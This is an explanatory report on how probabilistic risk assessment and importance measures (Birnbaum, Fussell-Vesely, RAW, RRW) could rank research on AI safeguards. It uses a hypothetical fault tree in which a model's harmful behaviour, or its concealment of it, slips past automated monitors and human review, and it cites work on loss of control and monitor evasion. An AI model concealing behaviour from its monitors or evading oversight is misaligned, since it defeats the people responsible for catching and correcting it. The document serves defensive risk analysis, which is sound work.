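# Ranking AI safeguard research by Birnbaum importance or by finite parameter changes

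## Risk models of AI safeguards and the ranking problem

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) computes the probability or frequency of a harmful outcome from the probabilities of the events that lead to it. Engineers turned to it for accidents, such as reactor core meltdowns, that are too rare to estimate from past counts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of PRA's two main tools, fault trees and event trees, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts.

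Developers of AI systems also depend on safeguards that can fail. Training may leave a model with harmful behaviour, a monitor may miss that behaviour, and a thief may get past the security around the model. A PRA of such a system contains a failure probability for each safeguard, and research can lower some of those probabilities. Money and researchers are scarce, so a funder would like to know which improvement would reduce the risk most. Reliability engineers have formulas for this, called importance measures, which score each event in a risk model by how much it matters to the total risk. Birnbaum importance is a derivative, so it gives the effect of a very small change in an event's probability. Other measures use larger changes, such as removing a failure completely, making it certain, or changing its probability by the amount a particular project would.

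### From basic events to a risk metric

A fault tree starts from the harmful outcome, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The analyst joins the causes with logic gates: an AND gate where all of them must be present, and an OR gate where any one is enough. The branching stops at basic events, the smallest events in the model that have their own probability. (An event tree runs the other way, from an initiating event forward through the success or failure of each protective layer.)

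Suppose a developer trains one major AI model a year and wants to know how many severe incidents to expect each year. The fault tree has four basic events.

| Event | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| T | Training leaves harmful behaviour in the model | t = 0.2 |
| M | An automated monitor misses the behaviour | m = 0.3 |
| V | Human review misses it as well | v = 0.5 |
| W | An outsider steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and misuses them | w = 0.01 |

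The developer and the numbers are hypothetical, so results calculated from them illustrate the arithmetic of ranking and do not estimate real AI risk.

A severe incident follows if T, M and V all occur, or if W occurs. In the tree, T, M and V feed into an AND gate, and that gate and W feed into an OR gate just below the top event. The analyst uses the gates to find the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that cause the outcome and contain no unnecessary events. The minimal cut sets here are {T, M, V} and {W}. The set {T, M, V, W} would also cause an incident, but it is not minimal because W alone is enough.

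Cut sets are harder to see in larger trees. Suppose the monitor and the human reviewers read the same activity log, and a logging fault L disables both checks. Harmful behaviour now gets through if T occurs, and M or L occurs, and V or L occurs. Multiplying this out gives the combinations TMV, TML, TLV and TL. The middle two contain TL, so they drop out, leaving {T, M, V} and {T, L}. If the logging fault occurs, the monitor and reviewers therefore provide no defence behind training. Much of the practical value of a fault tree comes from finding such combinations, even before anyone assigns probabilities.

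The last step is to turn the cut sets into a single output, the risk metric R. In the four-event example R is the expected number of severe incidents in a year. The probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events, and R is the sum over the cut sets:

R = tmv + w = (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5) + 0.01 = 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04

The developer should expect one severe incident in 25 such years. Three quarters of the risk comes from training, monitoring and review all failing together, and one quarter comes from theft.

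### Why the paths add and when the steps multiply

The probabilities of the two paths add exactly because risk is measured as an expected number of incidents. Each path can produce at most one incident in the year. In one, a model behaves harmfully, and in the other, a thief misuses a copy. A year with both counts as two incidents, so the expected number is the sum of the two probabilities, whether or not the paths are independent.

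The probability of at least one incident differs slightly from the expected number of incidents. If the paths are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − 0.03)(1 − 0.01), or 0.0397, because a year with both kinds of incident counts once instead of twice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to combine alternative routes to the same attack, which makes sense because an attacker who succeeds by one route gains little from another. The two metrics are nearly equal at small probabilities but differ more when failures are common. For example, paths with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 give an expected count of 1.1 incidents but a 0.8 chance of at least one.

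Adding the probabilities of the cut sets would also give an overestimate in the tree with the logging fault, because {T, M, V} and {T, L} can both occur in the same incident. If L had a probability of 0.1, addition would give 0.05 for that part of the tree instead of the correct 0.047.

The chance that T, M and V all occur equals the chance of T, times the chance of M given T, times the chance of V given both. If the developer has measured m and v under those conditions, the baseline figure of 0.03 is correct without assuming independence. Using the formula to predict the effect of research, however, requires assuming that a change in one parameter leaves the others the same. Halving m from 0.3 to 0.15 lowers R from 0.04 to 0.025 if v stays at 0.5. But a better monitor may catch the obvious cases and leave the subtle ones to the reviewers, who would then miss a larger share. If v rose to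 0.7 as a result, R would fall only to 0.031, and the project would reduce R by 0.009 incidents a year instead of 0.015.

The example assumes that this does not happen, and that each probability can change while the others stay fixed. The assumption is convenient but probably false for many real safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, and that modellers can rarely justify this because the capabilities an AI system needs at different steps tend to rise together. They explain that modellers do it anyway because the number of pairs of parameters that might be correlated grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, from ten pairs for five parameters to 45 for ten, and modellers would have to estimate each correlation from poor data.

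### Multilinearity

With independent events, R has a simple algebraic form. It is multilinear, meaning linear in each variable when all the others are held fixed. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on system reliability, shows that this holds for independent components in general by what he calls pivotal decomposition. The idea is to split the calculation on whether one chosen event occurs. For the monitor:

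R = m × (R if M is certain) + (1 − m) × (R if M is impossible)

Neither term in brackets contains m, so R is linear in m. If the monitor always fails, R is (0.2 × 0.5) + 0.01 = 0.11. If it never fails, only theft remains and R is 0.01. Substituting these values gives R = 0.01 + 0.10m, which is 0.04 at the present value of m = 0.3. Every reduction of 0.1 in m removes 0.01 from R, whether m goes from 0.3 to 0.2 or from 0.1 to zero. The risk model therefore has no diminishing returns as a single safeguard improves, although the research needed for each further step may well get harder.

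However, R is linear in each parameter separately but not in the parameters jointly. Halving either m or v alone lowers R by 0.015, but halving both lowers it by 0.0225 rather than 0.03, because the second halving acts on a risk that the first has already reduced. The 0.0075 difference is an interaction term, the part of the risk change that arises only because two parameters change together.

The same curvature appears in a single parameter if that parameter affects more than one basic event. Let s measure how well a model conceals harmful behaviour, and suppose that both miss probabilities are proportional to it, with m = 0.3s and v = 0.5s. Then R = 0.03s² + 0.01, which is not linear in s. Research that halved s from 1 to 0.5 would lower R by 0.0225, exactly as if it had halved both m and v. R is thus multilinear in the probabilities of the basic events, but not always in the quantities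 that a research project changes. Projects on concealment are not unusual, so ranking methods that assume linearity need to be applied to them with care.

### The ranking question

In its simplest form the question is as follows. A project would change one parameter x from its present value to a new one. By how much would R fall? Writing R(x) for the risk at a given value of x, with everything else fixed, the quantity of interest is

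fall in risk = R(present x) − R(new x)

and the best project is the one with the largest fall. This form leaves out cost, so it compares projects that cost the same. It also treats all severe incidents as equally bad.

Suppose a monitor project would reduce the monitor's miss probability from 0.3 to 0.2, and a security project would halve the probability of theft from 0.01 to 0.005. The monitor project would lower R by 0.01 and the security project by 0.005, so the monitor project ranks first. But if the monitor project reduced the miss probability only to 0.27, R would fall by 0.003 and the security project would rank first. The fault tree is the same in both cases. It gives the function R and the current parameter values but not how far research can move them, so an importance measure has to assume those changes, explicitly or implicitly.

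Ranking research in this sense differs from ranking dangers. The path through training, monitoring and review carries three times as much risk as theft, which is a good reason to worry about it, but a project on that path is a good investment only if it can change one of the three probabilities enough.

### Published AI risk models in 2025 and 2026

Models of AI risk are much less settled than models of nuclear risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review, describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI systems as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical sectors. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say that a risk model needs both causal scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimates of how likely and severe each scenario is. They found that most current work supplies only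 one of these. Capability benchmarks measure what an AI system can do but not what harm follows, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) do not aim to cover every scenario.

Jackson and colleagues compare the two most developed proposals in a workshop paper. One proposal is to build a separate model for each representative scenario. In the version by Murray and colleagues, a scenario's risk is how often somebody starts a chain of events, times the probability that the chain runs to the end, times the resulting harm. AND gates combine the steps an attacker must complete, and OR gates combine alternative steps, so the larger network contains fragments of fault trees.

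*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading state agencies. Its risk metric is expected economic loss per year, the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Human experts and language models prompted to act as experts supplied the values. This product is linear in each factor when the other three are fixed, so the algebra of the path tmv also applies here. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with AI systems at the level of late 2025 than without AI. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions, and presents them mainly so that others can say where they disagree.

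These nine models are also hard to use for safeguard research because their estimates concern attackers with unrestricted access to an AI system, and so leave out the developer's own safeguards. To estimate the value of a better misuse monitor, a researcher would first have to add an event for the monitor's failure.

The second proposal includes defences from the start. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson and others, sketches one for phishing. In this network, whether an employee opens a malicious email depends on both the attacker's side, such as the AI system's command of language, and the defender's, such as email filtering. Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees,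 whose fixed structure they consider ill suited to frequent updating. They also note that the probability tables can grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex, and that a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to a new defence.

Of the harms covered, cyberattacks have received by far the most detailed treatment. The workshop paper also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and some parts of loss of control, where people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies measures of misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, much as the example multiplies t, m and v, but the product is a score and not a probability. The framework uses these components to choose mitigations for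 a given AI model.

None of these works ranks research directions by their effect on a risk metric, though some come near it. Murray and colleagues say that prioritising defences is one of the main uses of their method, because step-by-step models reveal the bottlenecks in an attack. They report two importance measures for the nine cyber models, but neither covers the effect of a safeguard project. The first, a Shapley attribution, divides the AI-related change in risk among the factors behind it. Because the factors multiply, the team works with logarithms, so each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its own multiplier. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, the shares would be one third and two thirds. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. This attribution measures how AI helps attackers, but defenders may not be able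 to easily lower a factor that AI has raised a great deal. The second measure, Borgonovo's delta, captures how strongly the spread of the total risk depends on each uncertain factor, which indicates where better information would help. All four factors contributed similarly on this measure.

*Toward Risk Thresholds* poses the ranking question almost directly: ["Which defensive measure offers the most significant risk reduction?"](#) 

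*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* would address the ranking problem by varying the probabilities at the edges of the network and observing the effect on the final risk, but its phishing network only illustrates the structure and does not yet provide an answer.

A risk model with poor estimates may still rank interventions usefully. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models could differ widely on expected annual damage and still put the same interventions in the same order, and that the order may matter more for decisions. They also suggest checking whether the order of importance among variables stays the same when the experts' inputs change. It is reasonable to hope that rankings hold up even when the estimates are poor, but this has not yet been tested for AI safeguards.

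One model of a system that uses machine learning does include measures from the reliability tradition. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) studies the perception system of an automated vehicle, in which two sensors can both miss an object. It scores four conditions that trigger such misses (small objects, occlusion, dense traffic and distance) by Birnbaum importance and by risk reduction worth, which compares present risk with the risk if the condition never arose. It calculates both measures in a fault tree with independent events and in a Bayesian network in which occlusion depends on traffic and object size. Occlusion ranked third of the four by Birnbaum importance in the fault tree and first in the network, but it ranked last in both by risk reduction worth. The order therefore depended on both the measure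 and the assumption of independence. The data are illustrative, and the paper ranks driving conditions, not research projects.

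## The case for ranking by the derivative

In 1969 the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a way to measure how much each component matters to the reliability of a system. One use he suggested was deciding which components should receive further research and development. A funder choosing among AI safeguards faces a similar problem.

Birnbaum importance, B, is the probability that an event is critical. An event is critical when, given how the other events turned out, harm follows if it occurs and does not follow otherwise. In the developer's fault tree, a miss by the monitor is critical when training has left harmful behaviour in the model and the human reviewers have overlooked it. For the monitor, B is therefore tv = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

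R counts incidents, so an event is "critical" here if it would add one to the count. A theft always adds one, even in a year when a misbehaving model has already caused an incident, so B for theft is 1. If R were the probability of at least one incident, a theft would be critical only in years when no misbehaving model caused an incident, and B would be 0.97.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) point out in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* that game theorists had a similar idea before the engineers. The idea was that a voter's power depends on how often that vote decides the result. If every event has a probability of one half, Birnbaum importance equals the Banzhaf value, a standard measure of voting power. This version needs only the tree, not probability estimates, which is appealing for AI because estimates there are poor, but it cannot rank the three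 safeguards in the developer's tree against one another because it gives 1 for theft and 0.25 for each of the other three events.

### Why the derivative gives the same number

B is also the partial derivative of R with respect to the event's probability x, meaning the slope of R as x changes and the other probabilities stay fixed. Since R is linear in x, the slope is the difference between its values at x = 1 and x = 0:

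B = (R if the event is certain) − (R if the event is impossible)

For the monitor this is 0.11 − 0.01 = 0.10, the same as the probability that its failure is critical. The two are equal because, for any fixed outcome of the other events, switching the monitor from success to failure adds either one incident or none. The average number of incidents added is therefore the probability that the switch adds one, which is the probability that the monitor's failure is critical.

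The argument holds only if the system is coherent, meaning that an extra failure never prevents harm. If one kind of monitor fault shut the model down, that fault would prevent an incident in some years, and the derivative would equal the probability that the fault causes harm minus the probability that it prevents harm.

It also needs independent events. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip prove that the derivative, the criticality probability and the difference between the two conditional risks are equal for every possible system only if failures are independent. Without independence, "R if the event is certain" could mean the risk in years when the event occurs, or the risk if somebody made it occur and changed nothing else.

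The earlier variant of the tree, in which the logging fault L has a probability of 0.1, shows the difference. The monitor fails with probability 0.37, counting both its own misses and those that L causes. In years when it fails, an incident follows on this path with probability 0.127, and in other years the path produces none. Someone using the historical record would therefore estimate the monitor's importance at 0.127. But a miss is critical only if training and review have also failed, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. The record overstates the importance because some misses occur when the log has failed, which also disables the reviewers.

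The usual remedy is to make L a separate basic event, so that M covers only the monitor's own misses. B is then 0.09 for M and 0.17 for L, so repairing the log lowers risk almost twice as much as improving detection, for the same reduction in each event's probability. Rausand warns that the derivative definition is not usable for components with common-cause failures, as here, at least until the analyst separates out the cause. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip note that the common cause and the component's own failure are still dependent after this separation if the analyst defines them as mutually exclusive. L and M avoid this problem because both can occur in the same year.

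### Why the size of the change does not matter for one event

A common objection to derivatives is that they are only local. The slope of a curve at one point is a good guide to the effect of small changes but may be misleading for large ones, and a research project might cut a failure probability by half or more.

For a single event probability the objection fails, because multilinearity gives R the same slope at every value of x. Hence

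change in R = B × change in x

exactly, for a change of any size.

The result also holds for full-scale risk models. In *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, Borgonovo and Smith (2011) prove that the risk metric of a PRA is multilinear in its basic-event probabilities and in the frequencies of its initiating events, the events that start an accident. They also show that changing one of these quantities alone changes the risk metric by exactly B times the change. They apply this to a NASA model of a crewed lunar mission with many phases and systems. The proof does not extend to a parameter such as concealment, which affects several event probabilities. When several probabilities change together, the total effect also includes interaction terms.

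The strongest argument for Birnbaum importance is that once an analyst has B for each event, they can calculate how any proposal that affects one event would change the risk with a single multiplication, without running the risk model again. The same B applies whether the project is modest or ambitious.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) built a performance index for power plants on this product. According to the NRC training slides *Mitigating System Performance Index (MSPI)*, the calculation starts with the fraction of operating time that each line of safety equipment was out of service over the previous twelve quarters. It subtracts an industry baseline from that fraction and multiplies the difference by the equipment's Birnbaum importance to estimate the change in the frequency of core damage. If B were 0.0001 a year and the equipment was unavailable 1.5% of the time instead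 of 1%, the increase would be 0.0000005 a year, which is below the one-in-a-million threshold for regulatory concern. A single term would be exact, but the full index is approximate because it adds such terms for several lines of equipment, along with similar terms for failures in use.

The NRC knows the size of the change because plants record their hours out of service. A research funder has no such record because the change has not happened yet. B gives the value of each unit of improvement, but not how many units a project will deliver.

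### The ranking in the four-event example

The four values of B follow from R = tmv + w.

| Event | Present probability | B | B × present probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (theft and misuse) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| T (training leaves harmful behaviour) | 0.2 | mv = 0.15 | 0.03 |
| M (monitor misses it) | 0.3 | tv = 0.10 | 0.03 |
| V (human review misses it) | 0.5 | tm = 0.06 | 0.03 |

Theft ranks first by a wide margin, although it accounts for only a quarter of the risk. In the model, a theft causes an incident even if nothing else goes wrong, so cutting the probability of theft by 0.001 prevents 0.001 incidents a year. The same cut in the monitor's miss probability prevents only a tenth as many incidents, because in nine years out of ten either training has succeeded or the reviewers would have caught the problem.

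The last column gives the risk that would disappear if the event became impossible, which shows how a small contributor can rank so high. Theft has a large derivative but a low probability, so even a security project that eliminated it would remove only 0.01 from R. A monitor project would achieve the same reduction by lowering m from 0.3 to 0.2, which may well be easier than eliminating theft.

Among the other three events, B is highest for the one least likely to fail, as is always the case with an AND gate. Rausand reaches the same result for two redundant components and concludes that an engineer should improve the more reliable one. This is sound if the engineer can reduce either failure probability by the same absolute amount, an assumption that the differential importance measure makes explicit. The assumption is odd here, because taking 0.1 off t would halve the failure rate of training,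 while taking 0.1 off v would reduce the reviewers' failure rate by only a fifth. If every project removed the same fraction of its event's probability, T, M and V would tie, and all three would rank above theft.

The ranking can also include costs. Birnbaum showed that, for small improvements, the best return comes from spending on the component with the highest ratio of B to the cost per unit of improvement. By that rule, the developer should work on the monitor instead of security if reducing the probability of theft by 0.001 costs more than ten times as much as reducing the monitor's miss probability by 0.001. A cost difference that large is quite possible, since the probability of theft is already down to 0.01.

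B can also be calculated for the parts of a safeguard. Suppose the monitor consists of two filters that miss harmful behaviour independently, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and that the monitor fails only if both do. The first filter's importance within the monitor is 0.6, the probability that the second filter misses. By the chain rule, its importance to the whole system is that figure times the monitor's own B, or 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. A team that knows its own subsystem therefore needs only one number from the wider risk model, the subsystem's B, to value its work.

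### A second calculation: two pumps and two valves

Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, study a system with two redundant trains, or parallel lines of equipment. Each train has a pump and a valve and fails if either one fails. The system fails if both trains fail. Over 24 hours, each pump fails with probability 0.069 and each valve with probability 0.047.

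A train therefore fails with probability 1 − (0.931 × 0.953), or about 0.113. Pump 1 is critical when the valve on its own train is working and the other train is down:

B for a pump = 0.953 × 0.113 = 0.107

For a valve, the pump on the same train must be working:

B for a valve = 0.931 × 0.113 = 0.105

The paper prints 0.116 for all four components, but its formula for the pumps gives 0.107. The printed value is the sum of only the first two terms of that formula, 0.069 + 0.047. The error hides the fact that pumps score slightly higher than valves. Valves are more reliable, so a pump more often has a working valve beside it and more often determines whether its train runs.

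The exactness result implies that halving pump 1's failure probability should lower the system's by 0.107 × 0.0345, or 0.0037. Recalculating the whole system gives the same fall, from 0.0127 to 0.0090. Using the printed value of B instead would give a fall of 0.0040.

The paper's main purpose is to estimate importance measures from a simulation without rerunning it for each component. Its estimate of B is the share of simulated histories ending in system failure among those where the component failed, minus the share among those where it did not. With 50,000 histories the estimates ranged from 0.111 to 0.119, and with 500,000 they were 0.105 or 0.106, close to the recalculated values. The method works because the four components fail independently. In a system where failures share a cause, such as the logging fault, it would reproduce the misleading figure from the historical record. Borgonovo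 and Smith leave common-cause failures to later work.

### The event's own probability

The standard complaint about Birnbaum importance is that an event's score does not depend on its probability. PTC's *Criticality Importance*, a help page for reliability software, argues that the measure can give high scores to very unlikely events that are hard to improve. A low probability often means that engineers have already worked on the problem, so the easy gains may be gone. Theft in the developer's model fits PTC's description well.

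B leaves out the event's own probability, and the exactness result depends on this, because R would not be a straight line in x if B changed with x. It also means an analyst can calculate B for theft without a reliable estimate of how often thieves succeed. Rausand recommends calculating B from rough estimates first, then spending most of the time on getting better data for the components that have the highest B. An error of 0.005 in the probability of theft shifts R by 0.005, while the same error in the reviewers' miss probability shifts it by 0.0003.

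The missing probability can also be shown alongside B, without changing the measure. In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä write the risk as R = aX + b, where X is the failure probability of one event, aX is the contribution from cut sets that contain the event, and b is the contribution from the rest. B then equals a, whatever the value of X. They plot each event on a map with failure probability on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical axis, and draw lines of equal risk through points with the same product of the two. Making a component more reliable moves its point to the left, and adding a backup moves it down because the component's failure is then less often critical.

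Their example has two pumps and two valves in parallel, feeding through a shared pipe. The numbers below are theirs, with the product added.

| Event | Failure probability | B | Product, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pipe | 0.00001 | 1 | 10 |
| Pump 1 | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| Pump 2 | 0.001 | 0.0101 | 10.1 |
| Valve 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.11 |
| Valve 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 1.01 |

The pipe is about a hundred times as important as pump 2 by B alone, but the pipe and both pumps lie close to the same line of equal risk on the map. Laitonen and Niemelä make the pipe ten times more reliable, which lowers the system's failure probability from 21.1 to 12.1 per million. Also making pump 2 ten times more reliable lowers it to 3.0 per million. The two reductions are almost equal, as one would expect when events on the same line change by the same proportion.

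The pump improvement also lowers B for pump 1 and valve 1, from 0.0011 to 0.0002, because failures in the first train are less often critical when the second train is better. Similarly, in the developer's tree, halving the reviewers' miss probability would halve B for the monitor, from 0.10 to 0.05. A funder who supports several projects in turn should therefore recalculate B after each success.

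On the developer's map, theft is at the top left, on the 0.01 line. Training, monitoring and review are lower and further right, all on the 0.03 line. The map answers the objection that B hides an event's probability. It only partly answers PTC's objection about events that are hard to improve, because it shows how far each point could move left but not how far a given project would move it.

### Frequencies and probabilities

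The other standard criticism is that Birnbaum importances can have different units. Borgonovo and Smith illustrate this in their 2011 paper with a model that has one initiating event and one barrier. The event has a frequency λ of 0.1 a year, the barrier fails with probability p = 0.1, and R = λp. Differentiating gives B = p = 0.1 for the event and B = λ = 0.1 a year for the barrier. The first is a pure number and the second is a rate, so the matching numerals do not mean that the event and the barrier are equally important.

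The apparent tie between the barrier and the initiating event depends on the unit of time. If λ is measured per month instead of per year, it is about 0.0083. The barrier's B then falls to 0.0083 while the initiating event's stays at 0.1, so the initiating event leads twelvefold although the underlying risk hasn't changed. Laitonen and Niemelä avoid this problem by leaving initiating events off their map.

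The criticism is correct for rankings by B alone, but not for rankings by B multiplied by a specified change in the parameter. In the one-barrier model, changing the frequency by 0.07 a year changes R by 0.007 a year, and changing the barrier's failure probability by 0.08 changes R by 0.008 a year. Both results are in incidents a year, so the barrier ranks first whether the analyst counts in months or years.

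The problem doesn't arise in the developer's example because all four parameters are probabilities. It would arise in the AI cyber risk models of Murray, Quarks and colleagues, where the four factors in the expected loss are counts, a probability and a sum of money. Ranking the four derivatives would be meaningless until someone proposed a change to each factor.

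## The case for scoring complete removal or certain failure

An analyst can avoid proposing a separate change for each event by applying the same extreme change to all of them. Setting an event's probability to zero shows how much the total risk would fall, and setting it to one shows how much it would rise. Neither calculation needs a forecast of what research will achieve, which appeals to a funder who doesn't have one. Nuclear regulators and plant operators have long used such scores, mainly to decide which equipment needs the strictest care.

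### Three measures and the algebra that links them

Fussell-Vesely importance (F-V) is the share of risk that comes through cut sets containing a given event. In the developer's tree, three quarters of the risk comes through {T, M, V}, so F-V is 0.75 for each of those three events and 0.25 for theft.

Risk reduction worth (RRW) is present risk divided by the risk with the event made impossible. If the monitor never missed anything, R would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, so its RRW is 4. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the risk with the event certain to occur, divided by present risk. If the monitor missed everything, R would be 0.11, so its RAW is 0.11/0.04 = 2.75.

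| Event | Probability | F-V | RRW | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (theft and misuse) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 25.75 |
| T (training leaves harmful behaviour) | 0.2 | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| M (monitor misses it) | 0.3 | 0.75 | 4 | 2.75 |
| V (human review misses it) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 1.75 |

Theft ranks last by F-V and RRW, and first by RAW.

The three measures are closely related. Write the risk as R = ax + b again, where x is the event's probability and b is the risk from cut sets that do not contain the event. Then

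F-V = ax / R

RRW = R / b = 1 / (1 − F-V)

RAW = (a + b) / R = 1 + F-V × (1 − x) / x

The second line shows that F-V and RRW always put events in the same order, so an analyst needs only one of them. The third line gives RAW in terms of F-V and x. If two events have the same F-V, the less likely one has the higher RAW, so RAW separates training, monitoring and review even though F-V does not.

*Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) derives the link between the two ratios from probability theory alone and points out that RAW can never exceed 1/x. An unreliable safeguard therefore cannot have a large RAW, because its frequent failures already count in the present risk. If human reviewers already miss half of all cases, missing the rest could at most double R.

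Since a is the Birnbaum importance B, RAW equals 1 + B(1 − x)/R. For unlikely events, 1 − x is close to 1, so RAW gives almost the same order as B. The two orders can differ slightly when failures are more common. In Borgonovo and Smith's system of two pumps and two valves, B is a little higher for the pumps, but RAW is 8.9 for all four components because making either the pump or the valve certain to fail disables its whole train.

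### Two definitions of Fussell-Vesely importance

Engineers use the name Fussell-Vesely for two slightly different quantities, which *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) distinguishes. The first is the probability of the cut sets containing an event, divided by the total. The second, which the paper calls fractional contribution, is the fraction of risk that would disappear if the event became impossible. The two are equal if the analyst adds up the cut-set probabilities, as in the developer's tree, but can differ if the calculation allows for overlap between cut sets.

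The two definitions give different results in the variant with the logging fault L. With L at 0.1, R is 0.057. The cut set {T, M, V} has a probability of 0.03, so the monitor's share by the first definition is 0.03/0.057, or 53%. By the second definition it is 47%, because a perfect monitor would lower R only to 0.03. The first figure is higher because it includes years in which training, monitor, reviewers and log all fail. A perfect monitor would not prevent those incidents, since the log fault would still let the behaviour through. Bäckström and colleagues recommend the second definition for setting priorities because it measures what an improvement could remove.

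The names also do not match the formulas consistently. *Development of Importance Measures Reflecting the Risk Triplet* (2025), a study from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, uses the second definition for F-V and lists "criticality" as a separate measure, one absolute and the other relative. The two formulas in its table give the same number when events are independent.

F-V and RRW are ratios, so they avoid B's problem with units. In the model with one initiating event and one barrier, F-V is 1 for both, whether the analyst counts in months or years. RAW only partly avoids the problem. Vrbanić and colleagues note that RAW is in principle undefined for initiating events, because a frequency has no natural maximum. Setting the frequency to one event per year multiplies the risk in that model by 10, and setting it to one per month multiplies the risk by 120.

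### Reducing risk and keeping it low

The opposite rankings of theft make more sense given that the two measures were meant for different purposes. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), written for the NRC, recommends RRW for "prioritizing feature improvements which can most reduce the risk". It recommends RAW for finding the features that matter most in "reliability assurance and maintenance activities", meaning the features a plant must keep working.

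*Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) then applied both measures to existing risk assessments of nuclear plants. The scores varied by orders of magnitude within and between plants, and the systems and human actions important for reducing risk were often not the ones important for controlling it. Theft in the developer's tree fits this pattern. Security is already good, so improving it can remove only a quarter of the risk, but losing it would be far worse than losing any other safeguard.

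The 1983 report also defined both measures as differences instead of ratios, according to Vrbanić and colleagues. In that form they add up to B:

B = (risk with the event certain − present risk) + (present risk − risk with the event impossible)

For theft this is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, and for the monitor it is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. Almost all of theft's high Birnbaum score therefore comes from how much worse things could get.

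By the paper's account, a funder who wants to lower risk should look at RRW or F-V. RAW becomes relevant when safeguards would get worse without a project. Suppose that thieves are getting better and that, without new security research, the probability of theft would rise from 0.01 to 0.05. Research that kept it at 0.01 would prevent 0.04 incidents a year, more than a project that made training perfect would. RAW helps identify such cases, though it exaggerates them by assuming that theft becomes certain.

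Sometimes certain failure describes the actual situation. *Importance measures in risk-informed decision making* (2011) recommends the measure (under the name risk increase factor) for decisions about components that have already failed or that an operator plans to take out of service. If the developer switched off the monitor for a two-week upgrade, R would rise from 0.04 to 0.11 a year during that time. Assuming that risk builds up evenly over the year, the upgrade would add about 0.07 × 2/52, or 0.0027 incidents. The developer could compare that with the benefit of the new monitor.

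### Why nuclear regulators adopted them

US regulations impose extra requirements, such as quality assurance and testing under accident conditions, on equipment that a nuclear plant relies on in an accident. The NRC called these "special treatment requirements" in a 2004 rule (Federal Register, 2004). It wanted to stop applying them to equipment that matters little for safety, so it needed a way to sort thousands of components.

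Nobody could say how much less reliable a pump would become if it no longer received special treatment, so nobody could directly calculate how much the core damage frequency would rise. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC, held that decisions are best made by calculating their effect on the risk metric itself. It presented importance measures as a tool for important cases in which that effect is hard to calculate. A funder of AI safeguard research is in a similar position if it cannot estimate how much a project will change a failure probability.

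NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US industry, wrote the guideline for applying the rule. A component becomes a candidate for the "safety-significant" category if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its F-V, added up over all the ways it can fail, is above 0.005
- its RAW is above 2
- the RAW of a common-cause failure that includes it is above 20

An F-V of 0.005 means that perfecting the component would remove about half a percent of the risk, and a RAW of 2 means that losing it would double the risk. In the guideline's example, a valve has an F-V of 0.011, a RAW of 1.7 and a common-cause RAW of 54, so it qualifies on F-V and common-cause RAW. Using both kinds of measure makes the screen cautious, because it excludes a component only if improving it would reduce the risk very little and its failure would add very little. A panel of experts then reviews the results,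 along with information that the risk model leaves out.

These measures are still in use. The 2025 Japanese study lists F-V and RAW as the measures for the 2004 rule, and F-V, RAW and RRW for the US maintenance rule. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) included a small conforming amendment to the 2004 rule, so that rule was still in force in December 2025. The NRC (2026) has since proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing, including the part of the regulations that contains the 2004 rule, so the details may change.

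The thresholds are conventions. ACRS reported in 2000 that some plants used other cut-offs, such as an F-V above 0.1 or a RAW above 100, and that the relationship between any of these choices and core damage frequency was unknown. Some operators used no importance measures and instead looked for sets of equipment sufficient to prevent an accident. The committee thought this might have advantages for defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection.

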